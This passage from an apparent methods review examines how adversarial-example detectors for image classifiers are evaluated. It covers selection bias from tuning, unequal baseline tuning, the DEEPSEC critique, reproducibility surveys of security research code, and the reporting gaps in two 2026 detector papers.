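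Not knowing which attack will be used may reduce accuracy only slightly if the detector has been trained on all the candidates. *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (2024) reports accuracies for separate detectors of 88.3% on the fast gradient sign method, 96.9% on the basic iterative method and 95.7% on PGD. A single detector trained on all three attacks reached 92.2%, about 1.4 percentage points below their average. However, the three attacks work in a similar way, and the single detector was never tested on an attack missing from its training.

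An operator who keeps several specialised detectors has to combine their results. The simplest rule is to flag an image if any detector flags it, but this increases false alarms. Six detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary images will together flag 26% if their errors are independent. Combining settings would add little with AmI, because an image that the two networks disagree on at β = 19 will usually be flagged at β = 8 too. Running all the settings at once would therefore flag about the same images as running only the smallest.

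The 2023 paper by Granese, Romanelli and colleagues offers a more careful rule. Each detector gives a probability that the image is adversarial, and the rule chooses the combined probability that minimises the greatest divergence from any single detector. If one detector gives 0.9 and two others give 0.1, the average is 0.37, but the rule gives 0.5. It would still give 0.5 with ten detectors at 0.1, so adding detectors that miss the attack doesn't reduce the influence of the one that recognises it. One mistaken detector also has more influence on ordinary images than it would in an average. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination did better than the individual detectors when all the attacks on an image had to be caught.

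Defenders who use attack-specific settings have to choose them on attacked images that aren't in the test set. Otherwise, a setting that happens to suit the test images raises the score, even for the known attack. With 100 images per attack, as in the AmI tests, a detection rate of 97% has a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99%, so chance could easily decide which of several β values scores highest. Defenders also need to report the FPR at every setting. If the detector will face unknown attacks, they need one setting, fixed in advance, and results for attacks that weren't used to choose it. AmI as originally described met this condition, with a β of 60 chosen on ordinary images, but the replication could not reproduce its results at that value.

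## How can unequal tuning of baselines make a new detector look better?

Researchers who propose a detector may spend months tuning it, then run each baseline once with its default settings. The new detector benefits in two ways. If the researchers try many settings on the same test images and report the best result, they will tend to pick a setting that suits those images by chance. A well-chosen setting also works better on new images, but the baseline might have improved just as much with the same effort.

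### The best of twenty noisy scores

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of μ, the value that an endless supply of test images would give. A test on a limited number of images gives μ plus an error, which is roughly normal with a standard deviation of σ. If researchers try k equally good settings with independent errors, the scores are μ + σZ₁, …, μ + σZ_k, where each Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The best of these scores has an average of

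μ + σm_k, where m_k = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz.

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so Φ(z)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 values all fall below z. The expected maximum, m_k, is 0 for 1 try, 0.56 for 2, 1.16 for 5, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The first 5 tries therefore give more than half the gain of 50.

Suppose a new detector and a baseline both have a true AUROC of 80%, measured with a standard error of 1 point. The researchers try 20 settings of the new detector on the test set and report the best, but run the baseline once. On average, they report 81.87% for the new detector and 80% for the baseline, a lead of 1.87 points. The new detector also beats the baseline 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

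An error of 1 point is realistic for a test with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images. The variance of a measured AUROC is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where A is the AUROC as a fraction, n₁ is the number of adversarial images and n₀ the number of ordinary ones. Q₁ is the probability that two random adversarial images both score higher than one random ordinary image, and Q₂ is the probability that one random adversarial image scores higher than two random ordinary ones. The Hanley–McNeil approximation sets Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an A of 0.8, these are 0.667 and 0.711, and the standard error (SE) is 0.0099, or 0.99 points.

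The table gives the standard error at several AUROCs, with 1,000 images per class, and the average gain from reporting the best of several equally good settings. All figures except the AUROCs are in points.

| True AUROC | Standard error | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.85 | 2.22 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
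| 99% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Selection inflates the score much more on small test sets. With 100 images per class and an AUROC of 80%, the standard error is 3.1 points, and picking the best of 20 settings adds 5.9 points.

These gains apply when the errors are independent, but researchers usually test all 20 settings on the same images. An unusually hard set of images lowers all 20 scores together, so that shared error doesn't favour any one setting. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the average gain is σ√(1 − ρ) · m_k. At a correlation of 0.9, the lead in the example shrinks from 1.87 points to 0.59. The table therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much luck with the images can add.

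The lead shrinks, but a false win may remain almost as likely. If the baseline's errors also have a correlation of 0.9 with all the others, the new detector still comes first 20 times out of 21. In practice the baseline works differently, so its errors are probably less correlated with the rest and a false win is somewhat less likely. Randomness in training or in the attack adds further noise that shared images do not cancel.

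### What a validation set leaves behind

The usual remedy is to choose settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, for the final result. This stops settings that happen to suit the test set from inflating the reported score, but a detector tuned more than its baselines keeps any real advantage from the extra tuning.

Suppose the true AUROCs of both detectors' settings have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 1 point. Measurement error also has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. The highest measured score among 20 settings then averages 80 + 1.41 × 1.87, or 82.64%. Error accounts for half the variance and so half of the 2.64-point gain, which means the chosen setting averages 81.32% on new images. A baseline with one untuned setting averages 80%.

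Using the validation set halves the new detector's lead, from 2.64 points to 1.32. Anyone who installed the two detectors with these settings would see the remaining difference. But it does not show which method is better, because the baseline would also have reached 81.32% with 20 tries.

The number of tries is also easy to undercount. It includes the values in a formal search and every layer, random seed or version of the method that the researchers dropped after seeing its score. A replication can add tries too, as when Ma and Ye chose a separate β for each attack on AmI.

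### When the choice of search decides the winner

Researchers choose the range of settings to search as well as the number of tries. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice of range can reverse a conclusion. The paper repeats a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to compare optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. When the search covered only the learning rate, Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step for each weight, did worse than two simpler ones, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and heavy ball. After a constant in Adam's formula was tuned as well, all three performed about equally well.

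Confidence intervals didn't reveal the problem, because the first result was statistically significant. A significance test checks whether chance could explain the gap between two chosen settings, but not whether a different search would have chosen better ones. Re-running the original code can't show this either, because it repeats the same search. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which restates the argument, ranks avoiding this kind of deception as highly as reproducibility.

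Cooper, Lu and colleagues define the problem in modal logic, the logic of what is possible or necessary. They imagine a demon, borrowed from Descartes, that can run any search it likes and delete any records before a reader sees them. Let ◇ₜp mean that the demon has a strategy certain to make p true within an expected computing time of t, and let Bp mean that the reader concludes p from the records. A way of drawing conclusions is safe up to time t if

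¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

In other words, the demon must not be able to lead the reader to p or to its opposite as it pleases. A cautious reader can always achieve this by accepting p only if the records support it and the demon could not have produced records supporting the opposite:

B\*p ≡ Bp ∧ ¬◇ₜB¬p.

The proof is by contradiction. If the demon could lead the cautious reader to both p and not-p, it would be unable to lead an ordinary reader to not-p, because it can lead the cautious reader to p, and also able to, because it can lead the cautious reader to not-p.

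Nobody can check every possible search, so the paper also gives a practical version for random search. Researchers run K × R trials, split them into R groups of K, and accept only conclusions that every group supports. The method is safe if R is at least √(t · e^(γK) / K) and no set of settings is more than e^γ times as likely under one permitted search as under another.

The number of trials needed for the guarantee depends heavily on γ. Suppose the demon has time for 10,000 trials and each group has 10. Researchers need 53 groups, or 530 trials, with a γ of 0.1, but almost 47,000 trials with a γ of 1. The guarantee takes few trials only when everyone already largely agrees on which settings are worth trying, and they may not agree for a new detector.

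In their own test, Cooper, Lu and colleagues used a looser rule. They ran 200 random trials per optimiser, repeatedly drew small samples of them, and recorded the majority conclusion each time. In 78.8% of 10,000 draws, SGD did not outperform Adam. That is enough to accept the conclusion if the required agreement is 75%, but the result would be inconclusive at 80%.

A preliminary search had moved Adam's constant to between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², where it far outweighs the part of the formula that adapts the step for each weight. Adam then behaves much like heavy ball, which probably explains why it caught up. Because a wide enough search can make one method behave like another, a detector paper needs to report its search ranges as well as its final settings.

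### Scores as a function of the tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting a curve that shows the best validation score a researcher could expect after 1, 2, 3 or more trials. This needs no new experiments if the researchers have already run a random search. The expected best of n trials is

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of observed scores at or below v, or strictly below it.

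Suppose four trials of a detector gave AUROCs of 80%, 82%, 84% and 90%. The expected score from one trial is their average, 84%. For two trials, the formula weights the four scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives an expected best score of 86%. If a paper reported only the 90%, readers could not tell how much of it came from the search.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, show that this estimate tends to be too low, and they derive an unbiased one. The bias arises because the formula can count the same trial twice, so in the example a "pair" can consist of the 80% score and itself. Averaging the better score over the six pairs of different trials gives 86.7%.

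Dodge and colleagues applied their method to language tasks and found that which model did best often depended on the tuning budget. In classifying the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression, a simple classifier, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of up to 10 trials, but the network did better with larger budgets. Each model had 50 trials, but a trial took 39 seconds on a GPU for the network and 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Equal numbers of trials therefore gave the network 25 times as much running time.

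In a second case, closer to a typical detector paper, the paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared its own new model with three baselines. Dodge and colleagues retuned all four models and measured how many random trials each needed to match its published score. The new model needed 20, while the simplest baseline, which measures word overlap, needed 2. With many trials, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the ranking changed with the number of trials.

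These figures suggest that the original researchers tuned their own model more than the simplest baseline. If two methods were equally good and equally sensitive to their settings, one given 20 trials would on average lead one given 2 by about 1.3 standard deviations. However, the original paper did not describe its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the ranges, and different ranges would have given different counts. A person adjusting settings by hand may also need fewer trials than a random search.

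When a method wins after more tuning trials than its competitor, its lead may come from the method, the extra trials or both. A win with fewer trials is easier to interpret, because giving the winner more trials would not reverse the conclusion. A new detector that beats a baseline after five trials against the baseline's 50 has therefore passed a harder test than one that had 50 trials against the baseline's five.

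Readers can rarely apply this rule, because papers seldom report their tuning budgets. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 natural language processing conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

### DEEPSEC and its critics

An independent comparison can also be flawed, even though the people running it have no method of their own to promote. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) re-implemented many attacks and defences, including several detectors, on a common platform. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

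The table compares the success rates DEEPSEC reported for the four attacks with those Carlini gives. The saliency-map attack changes a few influential pixels.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's code on DEEPSEC's network |
| Saliency map | 76% | 95% | CleverHans, a standard attack library |
| Basic iterative, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | earlier published work |
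| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | earlier published work |

The result for the fast gradient sign method is the clearest because both figures refer to the same network. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini instead copied the network into CleverHans and obtained a misclassification rate of 61%. The original network also misclassified 61% of the altered images, so the copying did not cause the difference from the published figure. The finished version gives 66% without explaining the change, but both rates are about twice the published one.

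Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's own attack code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so the published 30.4% is typical of that code and the fault is in the code. Variation this large could also let chance decide many comparisons. With this standard deviation, the highest of 16 runs of the same code would average about 45% and the lowest about 21%.

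The flawed defence was adversarial training with PGD, which trains a classifier on attacked images. The original method made 83 passes through the training data, but DEEPSEC made only 20, used a smaller network than the original researchers recommended, and mixed ordinary images into training. Carlini suggests that these differences may explain why a weaker form of adversarial training did better in DEEPSEC's results, contrary to earlier work. Readers who see only the results could blame the method, when DEEPSEC's version of it may have been undertrained.

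The draft lists other problems that the finished critique leaves out, so they call for some caution. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the paper gave both the budget and the random first step as 0.05, while the instructions with the code gave 0.1 and 0.5. The paper also omitted the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, its code ran 5 rounds of search, compared with 10 in the original code. The paper didn't mention this difference either, though Carlini thought it usually had little effect.

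For detectors, the main problem was the false positive rate (FPR). Ling and colleagues tried to bring all the detectors to a similar FPR, but according to the draft the rates in their table ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% and its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for ordinary and adversarial images. It flags 36% of attacks at an FPR of 1.5% and 68% at an FPR of 9.0%. If a table listed this detector at both thresholds under different names, one entry would appear 32 points better than the other.

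DEEPSEC's attack comparison had a similar flaw. It tested only images that had already fooled the undefended classifier. An attack that takes a single step towards the class the classifier considers least likely had produced just 134 of these from 1,000. Against the PGD-trained classifier, 39% of them succeeded, or about 52. The multi-step version of the attack had 163 known successes, but it seemed weaker because its success rate was only 16.3%.

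On the DEEPSEC code page, Ling and colleagues say they have since reorganised all the code for readability and adaptability, but they do not discuss the critique there. Carlini points out that they could have checked their work against existing, correct open-source implementations. A coding error in a baseline can distort a comparison as much as poor tuning, and a coding error also distorted the evaluation of the defence SABRE.

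### Tuned classifiers in a 2026 benchmark

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on graph neural networks under a common tuning procedure. They argue that earlier papers often tested a new attack under more favourable conditions than its rivals, and that many attacked a classifier with fixed settings not tuned for the data.

Ngo and colleagues' benchmark covers seven attacks on six datasets, in more than 453,000 training runs. For each dataset, they made five random splits into training, validation and test nodes. They tuned the classifier under attack on the validation nodes and repeated each test three times. The attacks rely on a substitute classifier because the attacker can't see the real one, and they tuned the substitute over the same range of settings. All the tuning used unattacked data, so no setting depended on knowledge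 of the attack.

Tuning the classifier changed how strong the attacks looked, but not always in the same direction. On CORA and a similar dataset, CITESEER, tuned classifiers were generally easier to attack than those with fixed settings. For one combination of attack and classifier, the share of misclassified nodes differed by an average of 15.27%. On a third dataset, PUBMED, tuning sometimes made the classifier harder to attack. Readers therefore can't correct an older paper's results by assuming that an untuned classifier always makes attacks look stronger.

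The rankings also changed between types of graph. Nettack, an early attack, had an average rank of 1.64 out of seven on graphs where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, and 5.48 on graphs where they don't. A simple attack that Ngo and colleagues had added as a baseline moved from 6.27 to 2.33. These shifts show that a ranking produced by a fair procedure on one kind of data may not hold on another. They don't measure the effect of tuning, because Ngo and colleagues tuned the classifiers on both types of graph.

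The simple attack picks nodes by their number of connections and their features, then changes their links, without using gradients or a substitute classifier. Against classifiers with a defence, this attack was the strongest of the seven in 19 of 45 tests in which the attacker altered the graph after training. If all seven were equally strong, each would be strongest in about six. This raises doubts about how much the more elaborate attacks add.

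Some of those wins may be due to chance. On PUBMED, with a defence in place and one link changed, the simple attack caused the classifier to mislabel 6.53% of nodes, while the best of the other attacks caused it to mislabel 4.27%. The standard deviations across runs were 4.63 and 2.25 points, respectively. With 15 runs each, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, too small to show which attack is stronger.

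This benchmark concerns attacks on graphs, so its percentages don't apply to image detectors. But researchers evaluating a detector face the same choice, because a detector usually relies on the outputs or inner layers of a trained classifier. If they developed their detector on the classifier used in the test and took the baseline from a paper that used a different one, only the new detector is suited to the test classifier.

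### What counts as fair in SORA

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast form of adversarial training, which makes the classifier itself more robust rather than detecting attacks. The paper uses one set of SORA settings for every dataset and network. For a fair comparison, it gives the baselines the best settings reported in earlier papers.

Teymourian and colleagues describe each baseline's settings and where they came from, including a few adjustments. One method's training collapsed on datasets with many classes, so they reduced the weight of one term in its objective from 4 to 1. For another, they used a lower learning rate that a later paper had recommended. Such adjustments are reasonable if the paper states them, as this one does, because a baseline that fails to train provides no useful comparison.

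The results depend strongly on how much a dataset differs from those earlier researchers chose their settings for. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier still classified correctly under AutoAttack.

| Training method | ImageNet-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SORA | 18.56 | 35.54 |
| N-FGSM | 15.52 | 1.90 |
| AAER | 17.18 | 1.89 |

SORA leads the better baseline by 1.4 points on ImageNet-100, which contains ordinary photographs, and by 33.6 points on PathMNIST, which contains medical images of tissue. The larger lead matters to someone who wants a method that works on new data without tuning, but it doesn't show how SORA would compare with a baseline tuned for the medical images.

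Teymourian and colleagues searched for better baseline settings and report that they either found none that worked well on PathMNIST or found some that did much worse on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10. Finding none is good evidence for SORA. Settings that work well only on PathMNIST are a disadvantage only if users need the same settings for every dataset. A hospital that classifies only tissue images, for example, would not be affected by poor results on CIFAR-10.

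The experiments that remove one part of SORA at a time all use PathMNIST. If the researchers also used PathMNIST results to choose SORA's settings, even a single fixed set would be partly tuned to that dataset, and N-FGSM and AAER would not have had the same opportunity. Results on a dataset that nobody had used in development would remove this doubt.

### Who should tune the baseline?

Using a baseline's recommended settings takes little effort and prevents researchers from choosing poor ones, whether by accident or on purpose. These settings work best when the new test closely resembles the original one. Otherwise they favour the new detector, whose settings suit the current data. They can also fail outright, as AmI's default β did in the replication. Before relying on them, researchers should check that the baseline roughly reproduces its published score on the original data.

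Equal search budgets adapt every detector to the test at hand, but an equal number of trials can favour a detector with fewer settings. Suppose a detector works well only if each setting falls in the best fifth of its range. With one setting, 20 random trials have a 99% chance of including a good value. With three settings, only 0.8% of combinations are good, so the chance falls to 15%. Limiting computing time instead of trials would favour detectors that run quickly.

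Earlier experience can also make equal tuning budgets unfair. As Dodge and colleagues point out, people who have used a method for years already know which ranges to search, and that work is hard to count. This can favour an established baseline, but it can also favour the new detector, because its inventors learned during development which values work badly and can leave them out of the search. They may report only the 20 trials of their final search, after running hundreds of informal ones.

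When researchers retune a baseline, they can include its recommended settings among the trials with little extra computation, so that the chosen settings never score lower than the recommended ones on the validation set. Reporting the scores for both settings also shows how much the retuning helped. If the baseline gains 5 points and the new detector leads by only 1, a wider search might have closed the gap.

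The researchers who invented a baseline are often the best people to tune it. They know which settings matter, can spot mistakes in a re-implementation and want the method to do well. For a fair test, they would need the same validation images and attacks as everyone else, but no access to the test set. If the new detector still outperforms the baseline, that is strong evidence that it is better. If it does worse, the reason may be that the baseline was tuned more carefully.

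Such cooperation is hard to arrange. Carlini and Wagner often could not get even the code from a detector's inventors, and tuning a baseline for a competitor takes far more time than sending files. Researchers could instead ask the inventors only to check the configuration and validation scores before publication. Someone who knew PGD adversarial training well could have noticed from a short list of settings that 20 passes through the data were too few.

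For most detector papers, the best main comparison gives every method the same search budget and includes each method's recommended settings in the search. The validation data should contain attacks that don't appear in the final test. If tuning a baseline takes too much compute, researchers can still run it with its recommended settings, but a small lead over it is weak evidence that the new method is better.

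## How much do published papers report, and can their code be re-run?

Surveys of computer security research have found that most papers leave out something a reader would need to repeat the work, and that at least half of the released code fails when someone else tries to run it. Adversarial example detectors are only a small part of these surveys, which cover subjects from password guessing to malware.

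Olszewski and colleagues examined 744 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Each paper reported a new result for a machine-learning model that its authors had trained. Two reviewers checked how fully each paper described its model's hyperparameters and training.

| Detail | Fully described | Partly described | Not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | 312 (42%) | 165 (22%) | 267 (36%) |
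| Training procedure | 410 (55%) | 166 (22%) | 168 (23%) |

The reviewers counted a paper as partly described if it said "we performed cross-validation" without giving the number of folds. They did not record how many settings the researchers had tried or how the baselines were set up. Probably well below 42% of papers therefore give enough detail to judge a comparison.

Code was available for 298 of the 744 papers (40%). That is slightly better than in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of ten detectors. About 1% of the papers promised code later or linked to an empty repository, and some of these still had no code years after publication.

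### What counts as a successful re-run

Olszewski and colleagues then tried to run all 298 sets of code. They followed the instructions and, if the code failed, spent at most one hour fixing it. They stopped any model training after 10 hours. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

By this standard, 56% of the artefacts did not run, 20% gave the published results, and 4% gave different results. Another 18% ran but lacked arguments or outputs needed for the comparison. The artefacts that gave the published results account for about 8% of the 744 papers.

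Someone who needs a baseline for a new paper may well spend a week on it rather than an hour, so these figures show how easily the code runs, not whether it can be made to run at all. The 10-hour limit on training matters less, because few artefacts ran but did not match the published figure. Olszewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study that rebuilt methods from their written descriptions and succeeded for 62% of 255 papers. That study covered different papers, but it suggests that a method can be repeatable even when its code no longer works.

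The 5% tolerance is loose for comparing detectors. If a paper reports an AUROC of 95%, a re-run passes with 91%, although a 4-point drop could easily rank the detector below a competing one. The rule is also hard to apply to false positive rates. If the published rate is 1%, a tolerance of 5% of that value allows 0.95% to 1.05%, while a tolerance of 5 percentage points allows anything up to 6%.

Many of the faults were mundane, and the most common was a missing or outdated software version. Some repositories lacked files that their own code called, and one needed a $1,000 oscilloscope to collect data that the researchers had not released. Another paper claimed a performance gain, but its program printed only "DONE!" and no performance figures.

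Two of the gaps matter especially for detectors. Only 17% of the artefacts included a trained model, and only 22% fixed the split between training, validation and test data. Without the trained model, readers have to retrain the classifier, so they test the detector on a different classifier from the one in the paper. If the split changes between runs, the ordinary images used to set the detector's threshold change too.

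### Badges for working code

Some conferences have committees that test the code of accepted papers and award badges. The highest badge usually means that the committee obtained the paper's main results. USENIX Security, one of the four conferences in the 2023 survey, introduced a committee in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues compared the availability of code before and after that year and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.068). This result is little evidence about the effect of committees, though, because the other three conferences had none during the period.

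*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, covered 2,009 papers from four other conferences between 2013 and 2023 and found code for 579. It kept the one-hour limit but widened the tolerance to 10%. Of the artefacts, 22% ran unchanged, 13% ran after small repairs, and 51% failed. Most of the rest needed special hardware or a licence. Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, came with code that ran and had been written to recreate the paper's results. Machine-learning papers did slightly better than average. There was code for 115 of the 324, and 39% of it ran.

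The share of the papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that still ran rose from less than 1% to 21%. Part of the second increase may be because newer code has had less time to stop working.

Two of the four conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, introduced committees in 2017. At ACSAC, artefacts that had gone through the committee were 7 to 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that had not (95% confidence interval). At WiSec the interval was −18 to 27 points, so the effect there is unclear. ACSAC's result may be better because its committee spends a month in discussion with the researchers, who can repair their code during that time. The difference may also arise because researchers choose whether to submit, and those with tidy code are probably more willing to do so.

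Even code with the highest badge may stop working. In the 2025 study, about two-thirds of the 22 artefacts with that badge ran. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 more, from ACSAC and a conference on privacy. They worked as outsiders hoping to build on the research would, without contacting the original researchers, and they too generally stopped after an hour.

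*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports that 12 of 97 artefacts had disappeared or lacked essential parts. Of the remaining 85, 23 needed hardware or software that the team did not expect most researchers to have. Of the other 62, 43 ran within an hour, 23 of them with less than ten minutes of work. Three artefacts had stopped working four months after a committee approved them.

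The overall success rate was 44%, but it was 69% among complete artefacts that needed only ordinary equipment. The difference matters for detectors because most need nothing more unusual than a GPU. However, the team used search engines and AI tools, help that the committees' badges were meant to make unnecessary. Mirkovic and colleagues tested only whether the code could be used and did not check the papers' conclusions.

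### An old graphics card for an old benchmark

*Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) shows what such repairs involve in adversarial robustness. It describes an attempt to re-run VeriGauge, a toolkit that compares methods for proving that no change to an input, up to a given size, can alter a classifier's answer.

They began with a recent GPU, an RTX 4090, but the toolkit depended on software too old to support it. They eventually found a GTX 1080, the model the original researchers had used for MNIST. Their first set of tests needed 18.5 GB of GPU memory, but the card had 8 GB. In the end they ran 16 of the original tests "more or less" successfully.

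Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracy figures with the published ones. Three were within 1 point. The other two were lower, at 78% instead of 83.27% and 28% instead of 35.87%. They see these gaps as a sign of poor reproducibility and warn that changes in software could widen them.

Chance may be a simpler explanation for the gaps. All five new figures are whole percentages, as they would be if each test used 100 images. With 100 images, the standard error is about 3.7 points for the first result and 4.8 for the second, so the gaps are only 1.4 and 1.6 standard errors. A paper that reports a re-run needs to give the number of test images for the same reason the original paper needs to.

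The number of figures that count as reproduced in this example also depends on the tolerance. Under a 5% rule, three of the five do. Under a 10% rule, four do if the 10% is relative to the published value, and all five do if it means percentage points.

### Two detector papers from October 2026

The table shows whether two recent detector papers used in earlier sections state the details that affect their scores. They are *Provable Adversarial Detection* by Kaul and colleagues and the paper on Lipschitz-margin detectors by Zhang and colleagues. Two papers are too few to represent the field, so they serve only as examples.

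| Detail | Kaul and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, from the clipping limits |
| Rounding of attacked images | not found in the description of the attacks | not found in the description of the attacks |
| Hardware | running time and memory; GPU model not found beside them | one Nvidia V100 |
| Baseline settings | one setting listed for each of four baselines; reason for the choice not found there | listed for randomised smoothing; not found in the descriptions of ContraNet and A²D |
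| Data used for tuning | validation data for the final classifier; not found for the neighbourhood sizes | not found in the implementation details |
| False positive rate | reported; differs between detectors | reported; differs between detectors |

Both papers report much more than the typical paper in the 2023 survey. Kaul and colleagues list every value they tried for their own detector, which is rare. Zhang and colleagues average over five random seeds and report an FPR beside almost every TPR. The remaining gaps affect how the results can be interpreted.

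Rounding matters a great deal for Zhang and colleagues because their budgets are small. Their main CIFAR-10 results use L2 budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.46 of a pixel level, and over a 224 by 224 ImageNet image by only 0.07. Real attacks concentrate the change on some pixels, but rounding could still erase much of it. The results may therefore apply only to an attacker who can send unrounded numbers directly to the classifier.

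### How the settings favour one side

Kaul and colleagues chose their detector's settings with a grid search, which tries every combination of listed values. The search covered 36 combinations of neighbourhood sizes and a smoothing constant, and 48 combinations of settings for the classifier that makes the final decision. Each of the four listed baselines has one setting.

The choice of neighbourhood size had a large effect:

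| Setting | Values tested | Accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Local neighbours | 8, 10, 12, 15 | 97.9%, 86.2%, 92.6%, 93.2% |
| Global neighbours | 3, 5, 7, 10 | 97.9%, 95.6%, 83.5%, 85.4% |

Moving from 8 neighbours to 10 lowers the detector's score by almost 12 points, although the paper describes the detector as broadly robust to the local setting. Its average score across the four local values is 92.5%. An untuned copy could easily score 5 points below the published figure.

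The best value in both lists, 97.9%, is also the detector's score against AutoAttack in the main results. Kaul and colleagues write that they chose 8 and 3 for all their main experiments based on this analysis. If the analysis used the same test images as the main results, the headline score partly reflects the luck of picking the best of several tries.

The baselines' thresholds also favoured the new detector. Kaul and colleagues aimed for an FPR of 15% for the Mahalanobis detector and MagNet, and 20% for feature squeezing, then compared all the detectors by accuracy. If half the test images are ordinary, a detector that catches every attack can reach at most 92.5% accuracy with an FPR of 15%, or 90% with an FPR of 20%. The new detector's FPR was about 2% on most attacks, and its accuracy was above 95% on 12 of the 13, so none of these three baselines could have beaten it on those 12.

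Stricter thresholds would also have made the baselines miss more attacks, so they might still have lost. AUROC needs no threshold, so it should show whether the baselines were worse, but the paper's AUROCs conflict with its other results. Against the Square attack, a random search that uses no gradients, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 91.2% of attacked images at an FPR of about 13%. At any higher FPR it must flag at least as many, so its AUROC must be at least 0.912 × 0.87, or about 79%. The paper reports 55%, so the AUROC and the detection rate can't come from the same scores on the same images.

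Feature squeezing's results also differ between tables. Its accuracy against patch attacks, which cover part of the image with a printed-looking pattern, is 67.8% in the main results and 89.5% in a test of how well detectors cope with unfamiliar attacks. In the unfamiliar-attack test, its false positive rate was about 10% instead of 21%, and it beat the new detector on the Square attack by 94.5% to 93.5%. The description of that test doesn't include any change to feature squeezing's settings. The paper used two patch sizes, which might explain part of the difference in accuracy against patches.

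Another baseline is BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself. Kaul and colleagues found no public code for it, so they rebuilt it from its paper. Their version had an AUROC of 72% against PGD on CIFAR-10. In the comparison described earlier, Yun and colleagues reported about 99% for BEYOND, also against PGD on CIFAR-10. The attack setups and classifiers differed, so the rebuilt version may be faithful. But the 27-point gap is larger than most of the leads that detector papers report, and readers can't tell which figure to believe.

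### When the false alarm rates don't match

Users of Zhang and colleagues' detectors set the largest attack budget to guard against rather than a conventional threshold, and the detectors reject more images as that budget grows. In the tests, the budget set for the detector matches the attack's budget. The two strongest empirical baselines, ContraNet and A²D, keep a fixed false positive rate instead.

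The slower of the two new detectors clearly beat A²D in one comparison, despite their different FPRs. On the ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16, at a budget of 0.1, it caught every attack at an FPR of 3.6%, while A²D caught 89.5% at 11.2%. Because the new detector did better on both measures, no choice of threshold could reverse the result at that point.

At a budget of 0.5, the new detector caught 99.0% of attacks with an FPR of 15.4%, while A²D caught 90.3% with an FPR of 11.2%. These figures don't show which is better, because the new detector caught more attacks but also rejected more ordinary images. In the main CIFAR-10 results, the new detector caught every attack at every budget, but its FPR was 29.9% at a budget of 0.1 and 93.6% at 0.5. At those two budgets, ContraNet caught 87.8% and 85.0% of attacks, with an FPR of 9.0% at both. An operator would be unlikely to choose a detector that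 rejects 94% of ordinary images, even if it catches every attack.

Matching the declared budget to the attack also gives the new detectors information that an operator wouldn't have. An operator who wants protection up to 0.5 has to accept the higher FPR even when every attack is at 0.1. A table with one declared budget and several attack strengths would be closer to actual use.

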